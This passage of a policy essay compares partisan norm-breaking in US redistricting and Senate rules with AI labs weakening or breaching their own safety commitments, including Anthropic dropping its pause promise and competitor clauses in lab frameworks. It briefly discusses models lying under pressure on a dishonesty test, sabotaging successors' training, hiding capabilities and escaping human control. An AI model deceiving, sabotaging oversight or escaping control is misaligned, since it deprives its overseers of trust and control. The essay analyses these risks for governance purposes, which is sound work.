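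Republicans recovered within three weeks. On 27 April, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida unveiled a map with four more Republican seats. Two days later, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the US Supreme Court weakened the part of the Voting Rights Act that had protected districts with black majorities, and three Southern states soon redrew those or similar districts. On 8 May, Virginia's Supreme Court voted four to three to void the amendment. The state constitution requires an election between the legislature's two votes on an amendment, and the legislature had held its first vote after early voting began. Axios' *2026 map swings back toward Trump* (2026) reported that Democrats were asking why they had spent $65 million on a losing effort.

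Some legislatures refused to join in. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois turned down requests from their own parties, Lieb notes, and new maps failed in the state senates of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland. In Indiana, 21 Republican senators voted with the Democrats.

### What the new maps gained

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 2008, so the new maps did not decide who controlled the House. Whether the maps helped Republicans at all depends on the measure used.

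Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes CNN's Aaron Blake, who found that Republicans had won only two of the fifteen districts they had tried to tilt their way, with one more going to a runoff in Louisiana. They had lost four of their five targets in Texas. Blake says the new map in North Carolina spread Republican voters too thinly and let Democrats take at least half a dozen Republican seats.

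Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, according to Rakich's *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026). The New York Times found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, and just barely (reproduced in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans*, 2026).

Rakich's comparison better shows what a party gains by breaking the norm, because a swing that large would have cost Republicans seats on any map. Harvard political scientist Kosuke Imai made the same point before the vote, telling Cameron that Republicans would do worse without the redraws (*Why Republican redistricting flopped*, 2026). The party missed its targets mainly because it had assumed its 2024 voters would stay. Trump would have won over 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the redrawn districts,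 according to the Associated Press (*Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*, 2026).

As of December 2026, the disappointing results have slowed the contest but not ended it. Indiana's Republican governor said after the election that only an idiot would expect another attempt at redistricting in the next session. New Jersey's Democratic governor also dropped the idea, citing maps that had backfired elsewhere. But Maryland's voters approved an amendment on election day that allows a new map in 2028, and New York's legislature has passed the first stage of a similar amendment.

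### Why one breach led to the next

Each breach gave the other party a method and an excuse. Republicans used Reid's 2013 procedure in 2017, 2019 and 2025, and each time they could say that Democrats had used it first, so they needed to defend only the latest extension. This makes the next step easier to take, even for a party that sincerely opposed the last one.

As the dispute over Bork and Garland showed, each party counts from a different first offence, so they have no agreed starting point for judging when they are even. Democrats can also cite the 1990s, when Republicans denied hearings to many of President Clinton's nominees, including Elena Kagan, his nominee to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the dispute over electoral maps, Democrats start with Texas in July 2025, while a Republican account in the Daily Caller News Foundation traces the fight to an earlier federal court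 case.

The two parties would have trouble agreeing on what counts as a proportionate reply, because each can pick the measure by which the other went too far. Republicans interviewed by the Texas Tribune called Virginia's map more extreme than their own. By number of seats it was milder, since it aimed to shift four, one fewer than Texas's. But Virginia has only 11 seats and Texas has 38, so Virginia's Democrats were trying to shift 36% of their state's delegation, compared with 13% for Texas Republicans. California's map matched Texas's five seats, which made up about 10% of California's larger delegation.

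In the Senate, each reply was broader than the move it answered. Democrats had filibustered particular judicial nominees. In 2013, Republicans blocked three nominees to the D.C. Circuit on the ground that the court needed no more judges, whoever they were. Democrats responded by ending the 60-vote requirement for almost every post, including thousands that had nothing to do with the dispute.

Retaliation then removed safeguards against this kind of conflict. The 60-vote threshold had given presidents a reason to choose nominees some of their opponents could accept. California and Virginia had assigned redistricting to commissions so that no party could rig the maps, and Democrats in both states had to bypass the commissions to answer Texas. Ballotpedia notes that Virginia's commission would have regained its power in 2031. Florida voters had added rules against gerrymandering to the state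 constitution in 2010. The Kiowa County Press reported that DeSantis agreed his map violated parts of the constitution but argued that those rules were invalid.

California therefore had to undo more than Texas did to seek the same five-seat gain, giving up a safeguard that Texas had never had. Texas could redraw its map with an ordinary bill, while California needed a constitutional amendment and a statewide vote.

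A rule that only a few party members still uphold can collapse once their party replaces them or they change their minds. Trump threatened to support challengers against Indiana's dissenting Republicans, and five of the seven who faced primaries in 2026 lost. In Maryland, the Democratic senate leader had refused to hold a vote on a new map, but after *Callais* he said he was open to one, and by August his chamber had passed the amendment.

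### Do both parties play equally hard?

Over the last two decades, the parties seem to have retaliated against each other, but one may have played hardball much more often than the other. Fishkin and Pozen argue that Republicans have played more of it since the mid-1990s. They also list Democratic examples, and in 2018 they expected more to follow, but predicted that Democrats would still play less hardball than Republicans.

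Fishkin and Pozen give several reasons for the difference in hardball between the parties. The parties differ in their views of government and in the voters, donors and organisations that put pressure on their politicians. A party that wants a smaller federal government has less to fear from a tactic that stops the government from working. Republican politicians and lawyers also tend to argue that the country has strayed from its true constitution and must return to it, and anyone who believes this can see a breach of recent practice as a repair. Fishkin and Pozen add that the Republican Party has moved further right than the Democratic Party has moved left, and that this is almost certainly one cause of the difference.

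In *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, the law professor David Bernstein (2018) disputes Fishkin and Pozen's examples. A government shutdown happens when Congress and the president fail to agree on spending, and Fishkin and Pozen blame congressional Republicans for the one in 1995. Bernstein replies that if Congress passes a spending bill and the president vetoes it, one could as easily blame the president. If Congress is to blame, then Democrats in Congress caused a shutdown in 1981 and eight more under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush. He concedes that 1995 was unusual because some Republicans openly welcomed the shutdown.

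Bernstein also thinks that Fishkin and Pozen undercount the Obama administration's hardball. For example, the administration stopped defending a federal law against same-sex marriage in court and pushed through a nuclear agreement with Iran over strong opposition in Congress. Some commentators excuse Obama's protection of young undocumented immigrants from deportation as a response to Republican obstruction. Bernstein calls this a fair point but says that "hardball in response to hardball is still hardball."

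Bernstein asks how anyone could weigh the cases against each other, even with a complete list. Garland's case might count for more because the Supreme Court matters more than an appeals court, or Estrada's might because it came first and weakened the norms that could have protected Garland. Bernstein leaves the question open, and it is a hard one for anyone who wants to settle the matter by counting breaches.

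Fishkin and Pozen (2019), in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, answer that Bernstein confuses reciprocity with symmetry. Hardball is reciprocal if both sides play it, often in response to each other, but it is symmetrical only if they play it about equally often and equally hard. If one party breaks three rules a year and the other breaks one in reply, the play is reciprocal but not symmetrical. Showing that Democrats also play hardball therefore doesn't refute the claim that Republicans play it more.

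Fishkin and Pozen use the government shutdown of 2018–19 to show that one can assign responsibility. Trump had said in advance that he would be "proud to shut down the government for border security". House Democrats kept passing bills to continue existing funding with no new demands, while Trump insisted on $5.7 billion for a border wall, so only he was using the shutdown to extract something new. They would also look at how earlier budget negotiations went, what each side wanted and how informed observers reacted at the time.

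This test is usable, and Republicans are not always the harder players under it. In the autumn of 2025, Republicans offered to continue existing funding, and Senate Democrats refused unless Congress also extended some health insurance subsidies, which made Democrats the harder players. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days. Fishkin and Pozen would make an exception for an emergency too recent for the last budget to have covered, but Congress had known for years when the subsidies would expire.

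The contest over maps looks more like their prediction, since it was reciprocal but lopsided. Republicans adopted maps meant to gain 16 seats, and Democrats adopted maps meant to gain six, or ten counting the map that Virginia's court struck down. Part of the gap reflects opportunity, because commissions and state constitutions kept Democrats from redrawing maps in several states where they might otherwise have done so. The totals alone don't show how much further each party would have gone without such limits.

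The legal historian Jed Shugerman argues that Fishkin and Pozen understate the imbalance. He distinguishes hardball from "beanball", named after a baseball pitch thrown at the batter's head. Beanball breaks norms in an especially antidemocratic way and tries to shut the opponent out of competition altogether. On this view, a tally misses the most important difference between violations if it gives a delayed confirmation the same weight as an attempt to keep the other party from ever winning again.

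Fishkin and Pozen find the idea of beanball promising but think it needs a clearer definition. They use it to warn against treating all hardball as equally wrong, because some does little damage to democracy and some may even be justified. The maps show why beanball is hard to define. Every gerrymander makes some voters count for less, which seems to qualify, but California's voters approved theirs directly, and the Republican maps did not prevent a Democratic landslide.

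### Retaliation or a common cause

The parties taking turns at breaking norms does not prove that each breach caused the next. Polarisation could be pushing both towards hardball independently. Their breaches would still tend to alternate in the Senate, because only a majority can change the precedents and the majority changes hands. Separating the two explanations statistically would require showing that one party's breach makes the other's next breach more likely than polarisation and opportunity alone would. Fishkin and Pozen, who survey dozens of episodes, say there are few straightforward ways to quantify most kinds of hardball. Bernstein also declines to attempt a numerical comparison.

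The maps offer some evidence that does not depend on counting. Virginia's amendment let the legislature redraw only if another state had done so first, and Newsom had offered to abandon California's redraw if Texas abandoned its own. Polarisation alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Democratic maps in those two states. Democrats were partly matching Republican gains as well as retaliating, since five extra seats in California would help them win the House however Texas reacted.

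Florida is a weaker example of retaliation than it first appears. Axios described DeSantis's map as a response to Virginia's vote six days earlier, but he had supported a redraw since August 2025 and had called the special session in January, citing the expected ruling in *Callais*. Louisiana, Tennessee and Alabama likewise acted once the Supreme Court had changed what the law allowed. Their legislatures had both a motive and a new opportunity, and would probably have done so even if Virginia had kept its old map.

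## How AI labs have weakened or broken their safety commitments

An AI lab can usually escape a safety commitment by editing its own framework, whereas a Senate majority has to overturn a rule in a public vote. Most of the labs' retreats since 2023 have happened this way. In a few cases, a lab released a model that its rules at the time seemed to forbid. The table covers the main cases up to July 2026.

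| Date | Lab | What happened | Type | Reason given | Rivals cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | Anthropic | Finished a round of tests three days late and left out some standard methods | Plain breach | The delay allowed better tests | No |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Moved full tests from every three months to every six | Open rule change | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough ones | No |
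| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Open rule change | Needless complexity | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust requirements if rivals had weaker ones | Open rule change | Rivals might release models without similar safeguards | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring protection against theft by skilled insiders | Open rule change | The main threats did not depend on such theft | No |
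| August 2025 | xAI | Released a model that scored 71.9% on a dishonesty test with a limit of 50% | Plain breach | The limit did not apply to a coding model | No |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require | Disputed reading | Ambiguous wording; the model lacked long-range autonomy | No |
| February 2026 | Google | Updated Deep Think a week before publishing a new risk evaluation | Disputed reading | The old evaluation applied, and Google had run further tests | No |
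| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause | Open rule change | One lab's pause would not make the world safer | Yes |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Weakened or dropped pause commitments | Rule change | None reported | Unclear |

Labs clearly cited rivals in only two of these ten entries, but those two changes are among the most far-reaching. The count may also understate the effect of competition, because a technical reason sounds better than a commercial one.

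### Plain breaches

xAI committed the clearest breach. At Seoul, it promised a safety framework by February 2025, but the version it published that month was largely placeholders, and a fuller one followed six months late. Gallagher describes what happened next in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to the labs' safety policies.

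The new framework included an unusually exact rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher reports no such exception in the rule, and argues that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models do. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

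Anthropic has admitted to much smaller breaches. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed them in its public log (Anthropic, 2026). Besides running tests late, it had replaced an autonomy test the policy specified, and in one area its tests did not establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. It then relaxed some of the rules it had not met, doubling the interval between tests and replacing the exact margin with a general requirement. This looks more like the drift inside one organisation that Barkett and colleagues describe than a response to a rival.

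### Disputed readings

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework links that level to safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

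OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI reads it as requiring these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that its internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies.

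Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

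OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but applied its strongest cyber safeguards anyway, calling this "a precautionary approach." OpenAI also had no definitive test of autonomy, but in that case it accepted proxy results that meant it did not have to apply the extra safeguards.

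Google's case came a week later, on 12 February, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google called the update "a major upgrade" in *The latest AI news we announced in February*.

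When the Midas Project asked Google about new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own evaluation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all week, while Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

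The published results were reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, the model stayed below the critical level in all five risk areas. It had reached the lower alert threshold for cyberattacks, but so had Gemini 3 Pro. Google describes the new model as "based on" the old one, which makes its first answer somewhat plausible, and Google may well have finished its tests before launch. But outsiders could not check this during the week when people were already using the update.

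### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had edited its policy several times before 2026, tightening some parts and loosening others, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, for example, it added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research. In the same version, it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model could survive and copy itself, and called for more testing instead.

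The promise to pause remained in the policy after these edits. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions because of other developers' conduct, but that many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment and divided the safeguards into two groups. The first group consists of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other labs do. The second consists of "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks every frontier lab should follow but will not promise to follow alone.

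For less advanced dangers, the two lists are nearly the same. If a model could help people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. These include access controls, security for the model's weights, and filters that screen conversations. Anthropic expects these protections to meet the industry standard as well.

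The lists differ on models that could help expert teams create new weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic recommends that labs make theft and jailbreaks difficult even for well-resourced attackers. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. The old policy presented this standard as Anthropic's own commitment. Now the company promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

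Two further thresholds concern what AI systems might do inside the labs. The first covers systems with enough access to sabotage the training or testing of their successors. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not do this, but itself promises only to report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk. The second covers systems that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic recommends that every lab then be able to show that neither a leading state nor the lab's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to several projects at this stage, including logs of all critical development work, but does not guarantee safety.

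Anthropic also dropped a lower research threshold when it rewrote its policy. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The rule was thus getting close to applying when Anthropic removed it. Work on the rewrite had begun about a year earlier, so the timing does not show that Opus 4.6 prompted the change. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

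The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If part of the justification is that other labs' models are dangerous too, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the highest research threshold.

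A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but they are not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will grade itself openly against them and try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic also kept several procedural promises, including an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. In late April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

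### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's official argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore weakening its commitment in anticipation of what rivals might do.

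Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the race as already under way. He told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that stopping training would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

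Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. Under that policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed the next threshold and the safeguards were not ready, it would have to stop while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky, as quoted by Gallagher, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted its assessors to be able to report a high risk without shutting the company down.

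Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not put some of the required safeguards in place in time. Its leaders thought models might cross the next thresholds within two years, but protecting the model weights from the most capable states could mean pausing for years. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, such as Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. The old policy had led many parts of the company to work together on those defences, and he doubts they would be as strong without it.

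He doubted that one lab pausing alone would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that paused because of such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

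Karnofsky denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma also take advantage of a rival's restraint, so he seems to have meant that he didn't expect these companies to return the restraint later.

### The case against it

Zvi complained that Anthropic had benefited from people's belief in its promise to keep the policy and should now accept the consequences of breaking it. He did not think the company should keep a bad policy merely because it had promised to. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuking a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even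 if it later wanted to break it.

The written policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic did not violate its terms by changing it. But these assurances went well beyond those terms, and Zvi argues that people relied on them when deciding how much to support the company. He expects the change to make other labs and governments trust Anthropic's promises less, and to encourage those who never wanted to slow down. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic does make a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

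The Midas Project agrees with Kaplan about the cause. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", and concludes that companies should not write the rules others judge them by. She wants something similar to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She also criticises Anthropic for publishing a separate, much thinner document just before California's law on frameworks took effect. That document became the legally binding one, so the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

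Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but warmed to it on closer study. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the old exception for rivals' conduct, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and report more about its risks, which they consider the best option. They stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

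Williams and Freund still see serious problems. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs may follow it in weakening their commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund would have liked more firm promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals. They also wanted a stronger push for regulation, since Anthropic's own argument implies that only common rules can solve the problem.

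They prefer the third option partly because they believe Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Someone who thought a pause was realistic would see the loss as greater. They acknowledge that a lab that made a great sacrifice by stopping work would send a credible warning, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect.

### The July 2026 safety index

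The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, makes the broadest claim about the labs' retreat. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mainly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the results, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

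The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger lines. Some companies now made pausing depend on competitors. The index also reports that, outside their safety frameworks, all four had banned military uses of their models and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic's change and OpenAI's provision for adjusting requirements are easy to verify in their published policies. But for Google DeepMind and Meta, the index's main findings rely on one reviewer's judgement and don't include the old and new wording or the date of each change.

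The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios notes that several prominent panel members share its concerns, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Another member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt.

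These leanings probably affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework. They also matter when the panel interprets the retreats. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may have made later retreats easier, but OpenAI had changed its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

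## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework. Such a clause lets a lab lower its safeguards to match a rival's weaker ones without breaking or rewriting its own framework. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had included a very narrow version, and Google DeepMind had adopted a competitor clause two months before OpenAI did.

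### How the clauses changed

In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced these clauses through successive frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 version was a footnote for an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop the catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

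In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate. The footnote had let Anthropic take a risk in order to prevent a catastrophe. The new clause dropped that purpose and required only that a rival have weaker protections and that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk be judged minor.

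Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not make its commitments depend on what rivals did. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept two weaker passages. In one, it wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. In the other, it said it might adjust the security around a model that was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The second passage is easier to defend than the February sentence, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one they could get more easily.

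OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
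- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

Another passage in the same framework allows OpenAI to take rivals' conduct into account without meeting any of these conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other labs' protections. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment.

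By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Microsoft and Amazon did so only vaguely. Meta counted a model as critical only if the feared attack would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means neither model is critical once two labs have equally dangerous ones, because an attacker could use the other. Meta did not make clear how it applied the test.

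### The wording in force in December 2026

OpenAI's competitor clause appears to be still in force. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said that the Preparedness Framework, the voluntary document that contains the clause, remained the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. This rule has no exception for what rivals do, though OpenAI still decides what counts as acceptable.

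Google DeepMind replaced its September 2025 text with version 3.1 in April 2026, so the two passages above show its position in late 2025. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update's stricter security standard but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The clause that would have let Anthropic lower its required safeguards lost its function in February 2026, when the company dropped those safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, was still in effect in mid-November. Its section on competitors mostly commits Anthropic to do more when rivals do more.

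### The case for comparing with a rival

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so labs often measure marginal risk instead. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, or the lab's own previous model. Williams and colleagues consider measuring marginal risk generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

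The defence of that baseline is simple. Suppose a terrorist can already get detailed help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model. If a lab keeps strict filters on its own, equally capable model, the terrorist will use the rival's instead, so the filters put the lab at a disadvantage and add very little safety. This argument is strongest when the rival has released its model's weights, because no later change of policy can recall the copies.

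Labs may also want to avoid a competitive disadvantage, but none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. Williams and colleagues point out that the disadvantage is not certain, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future regulation.

This reasoning is rare in other industries. According to the GovAI brief, an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, whereas the AI clauses compare a lab with a rival that has fallen below the usual standard. Biosecurity is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory working with a virus that many already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

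### Three things a lab would have to know

Before relying on the defence, a lab must judge whether the rival's model has the dangerous capability, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues think each of these judgements is hard to get right.

Labs have trouble measuring even their own models. Anthropic, for example, was long uncertain about its models' biological weapons risk. To judge a rival's model, a lab may have only press releases, research papers and published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. Labs have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps them make these judgments.

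Safeguards are harder to compare. A company may keep some of its protections secret, and an outsider who tests the model will not see everything the company did before release. Two labs can also reach similar protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar filter is weak evidence that a model is less protected. Labs seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's any better.

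The most important mistakes are overrating a rival's capabilities and underrating its safeguards. Either could lead a lab to relax its commitments when it should not, and commercial pressure gives a lab a motive to make both. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation addresses this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the requirement has been met.

The last judgement also requires a lab to decide how much extra risk is too much. OpenAI rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" one, but neither company gave a number.

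### When total risk stays the same

Even with perfect information, lowering a safeguard leaves the danger from malicious users unchanged only if several conditions hold. Williams and colleagues list three, assuming the two models are equally capable.

Matching a rival's weaker protections adds little risk only if attackers know about the rival's model. They may not, because information about dangerous capabilities is often not public, and an amateur may just try the best-known chatbot. If the lab behind that chatbot lowers its protections, the amateur gets help that he would not have found elsewhere.

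Attackers must also be able to switch easily. They usually can, but running a downloaded model takes computing power and some skill, so someone who already uses a commercial service may not switch.

Finally, two weakly protected models must be no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely. One model might be better at planning and another at technical detail, so an attacker could give each the part of the job it does best.

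Accidents are different because nobody goes looking for the most dangerous model. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice or encourages a delusion, it harms whoever happened to be using it. When a second lab relaxes its protections, its users are exposed too, and the first lab's users are no safer. The defence therefore fails almost completely for this kind of harm.

The case for relaxing safeguards because a rival has done so is even weaker for models that might escape human control. A rival's reckless release gives a lab no reason to think its own model is less likely to escape. If each poorly protected model has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 2% with two models and nearly 5% with five. The true risk could be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

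### Five labs and one weak rival

An invented example shows how much depends on what attackers do. Five labs have equally capable models, all dangerous enough for OpenAI's clause to apply, and each receives the same number of harmful requests. Lab E blocks only 40% of those it receives. The other four can lower their protection to just above E's level or all match the best lab.

| Lab | Blocked at first | If A to D match downwards | If A to D match upwards |
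|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 41% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 41% | 100% |
| D | 85% | 41% | 100% |
| E | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Unblocked across all five | 18% | 59% | 12% |

When the first four labs drop to 41%, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 18% to about 59%. But if every attacker was already using Lab E, 60% get through both before and after the change. In that case, the defence is right and the other labs' filters weren't stopping anyone.

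The truth probably lies between these extremes. If half of all attackers go straight to Lab E and the rest spread evenly across the five labs, the unblocked share rises from 39% to about 60%. Even if nine in ten go straight to E, it rises by four percentage points. Attackers would have to be extremely well informed for the drop not to raise the unblocked share.

OpenAI's conditions would do less to prevent this than they seem to. Lab E's weakness is real, so the other labs could confirm it, and they could publicly acknowledge the change. At 41% they would still be more protective than E, and they could publish data to show it. Only the condition on overall risk forbids the drop, and a lab could satisfy that one too by assuming that all attackers are already using E.

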